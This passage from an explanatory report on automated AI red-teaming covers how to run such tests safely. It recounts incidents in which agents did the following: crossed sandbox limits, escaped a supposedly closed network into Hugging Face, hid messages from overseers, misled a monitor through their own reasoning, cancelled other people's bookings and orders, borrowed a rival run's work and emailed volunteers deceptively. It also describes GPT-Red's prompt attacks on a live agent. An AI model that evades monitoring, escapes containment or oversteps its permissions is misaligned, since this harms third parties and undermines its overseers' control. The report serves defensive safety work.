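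An agent's reasoning can also weaken a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led the system to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the research model's case, the same system would probably have caught the incident only because the model wrote that it had done harm. Running such a monitor both with and without the reasoning therefore seems sensible.

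A closed network can fail too. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Some tests also need internet access. In the same month, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given access took unsanctioned actions in 19 of 122 attempts, according to the institute's report, which Willison quotes. A test with internet access needs a network that blocks connections to any system not on a permitted list.

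Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, but attacking is the model's task in a red-teaming pipeline. Anthropic also says hacking tests are unusually risky because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. Both reasons apply to automated red-teaming in general.

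Some evidence also comes from outside hacking. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming and data tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The rates depend on how the auditing model built each scenario. ZwillGen describes a case in which an Australian gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant cancelled another member's place on the waiting list, which moved its user up by one.

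The risk is greater when a research agent runs its own code, or when the target has working tools, than when an attacker like PAIR only sends text to a chatbot. A successful prompt injection makes the target do something harmful, so the target needs a sandbox as much as the attacker does.

### Before the run and during it

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out these rules, and the table lists the main ones with the problems they address.

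| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The testers wrongly believed that the network was closed | Verify the isolation before every evaluation |
| The models took the open internet for a simulation | State limits as instructions, not as facts about the environment |
| Agents looked for another way when they couldn't reach the target | Confirm that the task is solvable |
| Months passed before anyone noticed | Monitor continuously, and end any run that leaves its scope |

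The way testers word a limit on internet use changes what the agent can infer. If they tell the agent that it has no internet access and it then reaches a website, the website looks fake. If they tell it not to use the internet, reaching a website means it has broken a rule, whether or not the site is real.

The third rule is harder to apply to red-teaming, because nobody can confirm before the test that a robust target has a weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the break-in. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages they secretly left for each other. Agents that have solved a task have little reason to ask for help, which accounts for some of the difference, but OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up and that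 they tried riskier approaches as they went on. A red-teaming attacker therefore needs a fixed budget and a way to report failure without penalty. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no way to abandon its task.

Monitoring also has to cover every run, because harmful runs can be rare. Anthropic's first search found six among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer of a random 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of seeing any of them. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, said she was surprised the developers hadn't been watching in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

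Even a quick alert achieves little if nobody has decided what should follow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The breach followed in July. A rule that any unauthorised communication ends the run would have taken that decision away from whoever was on call.

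Anthropic's new monitor blocks a prohibited action and ends the task before alerting anyone. An ordinary safety filter wouldn't work in a hacking test, because it would keep stopping the model from doing what the tester asked. The monitor instead has to distinguish the systems that are in scope from those that aren't.

### Keeping runs apart

In *Claudini*, the agents that wrote attack algorithms worked on a computing cluster with unrestricted permissions. One of them, running on GPT-5.5, noticed that a Claude run was competing with it for processors. It read the other run's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped it, rewound its conversation to a point before the borrowing, and let it continue.

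The run was meant to test how well an agent does when it starts with one published algorithm instead of 33, so the borrowing was a problem here, although it would pass for initiative in most research. If the researchers had missed it, they would have credited GPT-5.5 with Claude's work and underestimated how much agents depend on the human library.

Borrowing also makes repeated runs less informative. The two *Claudini* runs against OpenAI's safety filter are good evidence that the method works reliably, because the second agent couldn't see what the first had found. If it could have, it might have mostly copied the first result.

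Sharing between runs can be useful when researchers plan it. Donaghy and Rastogi had searches with different models exchange programs, and they knew what each search had received. A pipeline should therefore give each run its own files and permissions, and route any exchange through a channel that it records.

OpenAI's agents show how much worse the problem can get. OpenAI had intended many of them to work alone, but they left each other messages about what they had discovered, including ways to reach the internet. Rewinding one agent's conversation wouldn't have helped, because the messages were stored outside any single run. OpenAI cleared the messages once, as a side effect of rebuilding the affected service, but within days the agents had found another way to leave them.

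### From a simulation to a live machine

Most attacks can stay in a sandbox, but a developer eventually needs to know whether they work on the real system. OpenAI tested this by having GPT-Red, the attacker it trained through self-play, attack the AI agent that ran the vending machine in OpenAI's office. The company Andon Labs built the agent.

OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy of the agent. GPT-Red could send attacks to the copy, see which tools the copy used in response, and revise. Once an attack worked, GPT-Red used it on the live agent and achieved all three of its objectives. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI then disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published its account in July.

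The rehearsal kept most of the trial and error away from the live machine. Automated searches often fail dozens of times before they first succeed, as those by Nasr and colleagues did. On a working shop, each failed attempt could have changed a price or lost somebody's order. The attack developed on the simulation also worked on the live agent, which gave some evidence that the simulation was realistic. If it had failed, OpenAI would have had to work out whether the live agent was more robust or the simulation was inaccurate.

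Consent is less clear in this case. The machine stood in OpenAI's own office and the sums were small, but OpenAI doesn't describe what Andon Labs or the customers had agreed to. The owner of a system can give permission to attack it, but that permission doesn't obviously cover a customer whose order disappears. A tester can avoid the problem by placing the order from a test account. Before it begins, ZwillGen identifies such accounts, the data that is off limits, the prohibited actions, when to stop and how to handle urgent findings. The people the UK institute's agents contacted in July hadn't agreed to anything. They included volunteers who maintain free software, and the agents sent them deceptive emails.

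### Who should have the attacks?

A successful pipeline produces working attacks and, in some cases, a model or program that can generate more. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that hostile users can't access the abilities it trained into the attacker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company will not release GPT-Red. By contrast, *Claudini* published all its attacks and the code for evaluating them.

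OpenAI has a strong case for withholding GPT-Red's weights. GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, and it doesn't need a target's weights. Other developers' models have presumably never trained against it. Training it took so much computing power that few attackers could build their own. If the weights became public, nobody could take them back.

Keeping GPT-Red secret also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison in which it beat human testers, and other developers can't use it to strengthen their own models. OpenAI could reduce these drawbacks without releasing the model, for example by testing other companies' products on request. It has already published a sample attack that worked on GPT-5.1 and that GPT-5.6 resists.

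*Claudini* argues that its algorithms do not make jailbreaks much stronger and work only with access to the target's weights. It adds that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, so secrecy helps only the attackers who would find them anyway. It also says that every new defence should survive this kind of automated attack before its designers call it robust, which is easier to require if the code is public.

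A delay can give developers time to fix a weakness before less capable attackers learn of it, so the argument about secrecy does not hold as a general rule. In this case, though, a delay would have gained little, because the agents were commercial products, the starting algorithms were already public, and a competent team could have repeated the work. Users of the open safety filter that the algorithms beat are the most exposed, and they also have the most to gain from knowing that it was beaten.

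The two decisions are therefore compatible. The case for withholding is stronger when an attack works without special access, when others would struggle to reproduce it, and when a fix is possible but not yet finished.

Developers can also release part of what they have. Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for others to study, but held back the rest to protect the organisations involved. It began notifying those organisations three days after it identified the first incidents. The two it could reach at first hadn't noticed anything, which is a reason to tell those affected even when the public doesn't need to know.

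### Findings that nobody fixes

A weakness that a pipeline finds remains until the developer fixes it, and fixes can fall behind. Anthropic ran into this problem in the spring of 2026, when it was checking its training environments for flaws that let a model cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each one, and flaws began to appear faster than the company could filter them out or fix them. In April, it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. During that time, it flagged more than 10% of those in use and put them back only after repairing them.

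Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. A flaw can therefore go unfixed even after a person has been warned about it.

Red-teaming pipelines can also produce findings faster than people can review them. If a person needed half an hour to confirm and describe each of the 579 successful attacks from one AUTORISE run, the job would take about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Grouping attacks that share a cause would shorten this considerably, but pipelines aren't yet good at identifying shared causes.

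A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, whereas the developer of a language model has to retrain it or add a safeguard around it. Retraining can deal with thousands of attacks at once, but the repair may not last, because a fresh search can find new attacks on the retrained model, as Samvelyan and colleagues found. A developer who can fix ten kinds of weakness a month gains little from a pipeline that reports a hundred, unless it also helps the developer decide which ten matter most.

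### What people still decide

In published pipelines, people still make most of the decisions that determine what a test means and what happens afterwards.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | OpenAI specified what GPT-Red controlled in each scenario and what counted as success |
| Definition of harm | Gautam and colleagues rewrote the judge's rubric so that merely discussing a forbidden topic no longer counted |
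| Stopping | The *Claudini* researchers halted the run that was borrowing from another, and told an agent to drop a shortcut |
| Release | OpenAI kept its attacker private, and the *Claudini* researchers published their code |

Researchers can make some of these decisions once and then leave them to a program. They can write a threat model as a list of permitted systems, and a definition of harm as a rubric. AUTORISE ran for 150 cycles this way. But in *Claudini*, researchers had to step in because of behaviour they hadn't foreseen, which a rule written in advance might not have caught.

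OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual's eight phases give a sense of how much of a test lies outside the automated part: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping (listing the places where an attacker could get in), exploitation, persistence (keeping access after the first success), impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

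The systems in the research literature mostly automate exploitation, the fourth phase. Many papers stop there and report a success rate. Some systems go further. Dreadnode's agent writes a report, and Mao and colleagues tested patches for the weaknesses they found. People still do nearly all the planning, and they judge how serious a finding is and make sure it gets fixed.

The decisions the table assigns to people fit OWASP's phases fairly well, with the threat model under planning, the definition of harm under impact assessment, and release under reporting. OWASP has no separate phase for stopping. A test run by people may not need one, because anyone on the team can stop it when something looks wrong. An unattended pipeline will keep running unless someone has set a stopping condition in advance and given a program outside the agent the power to enforce it.
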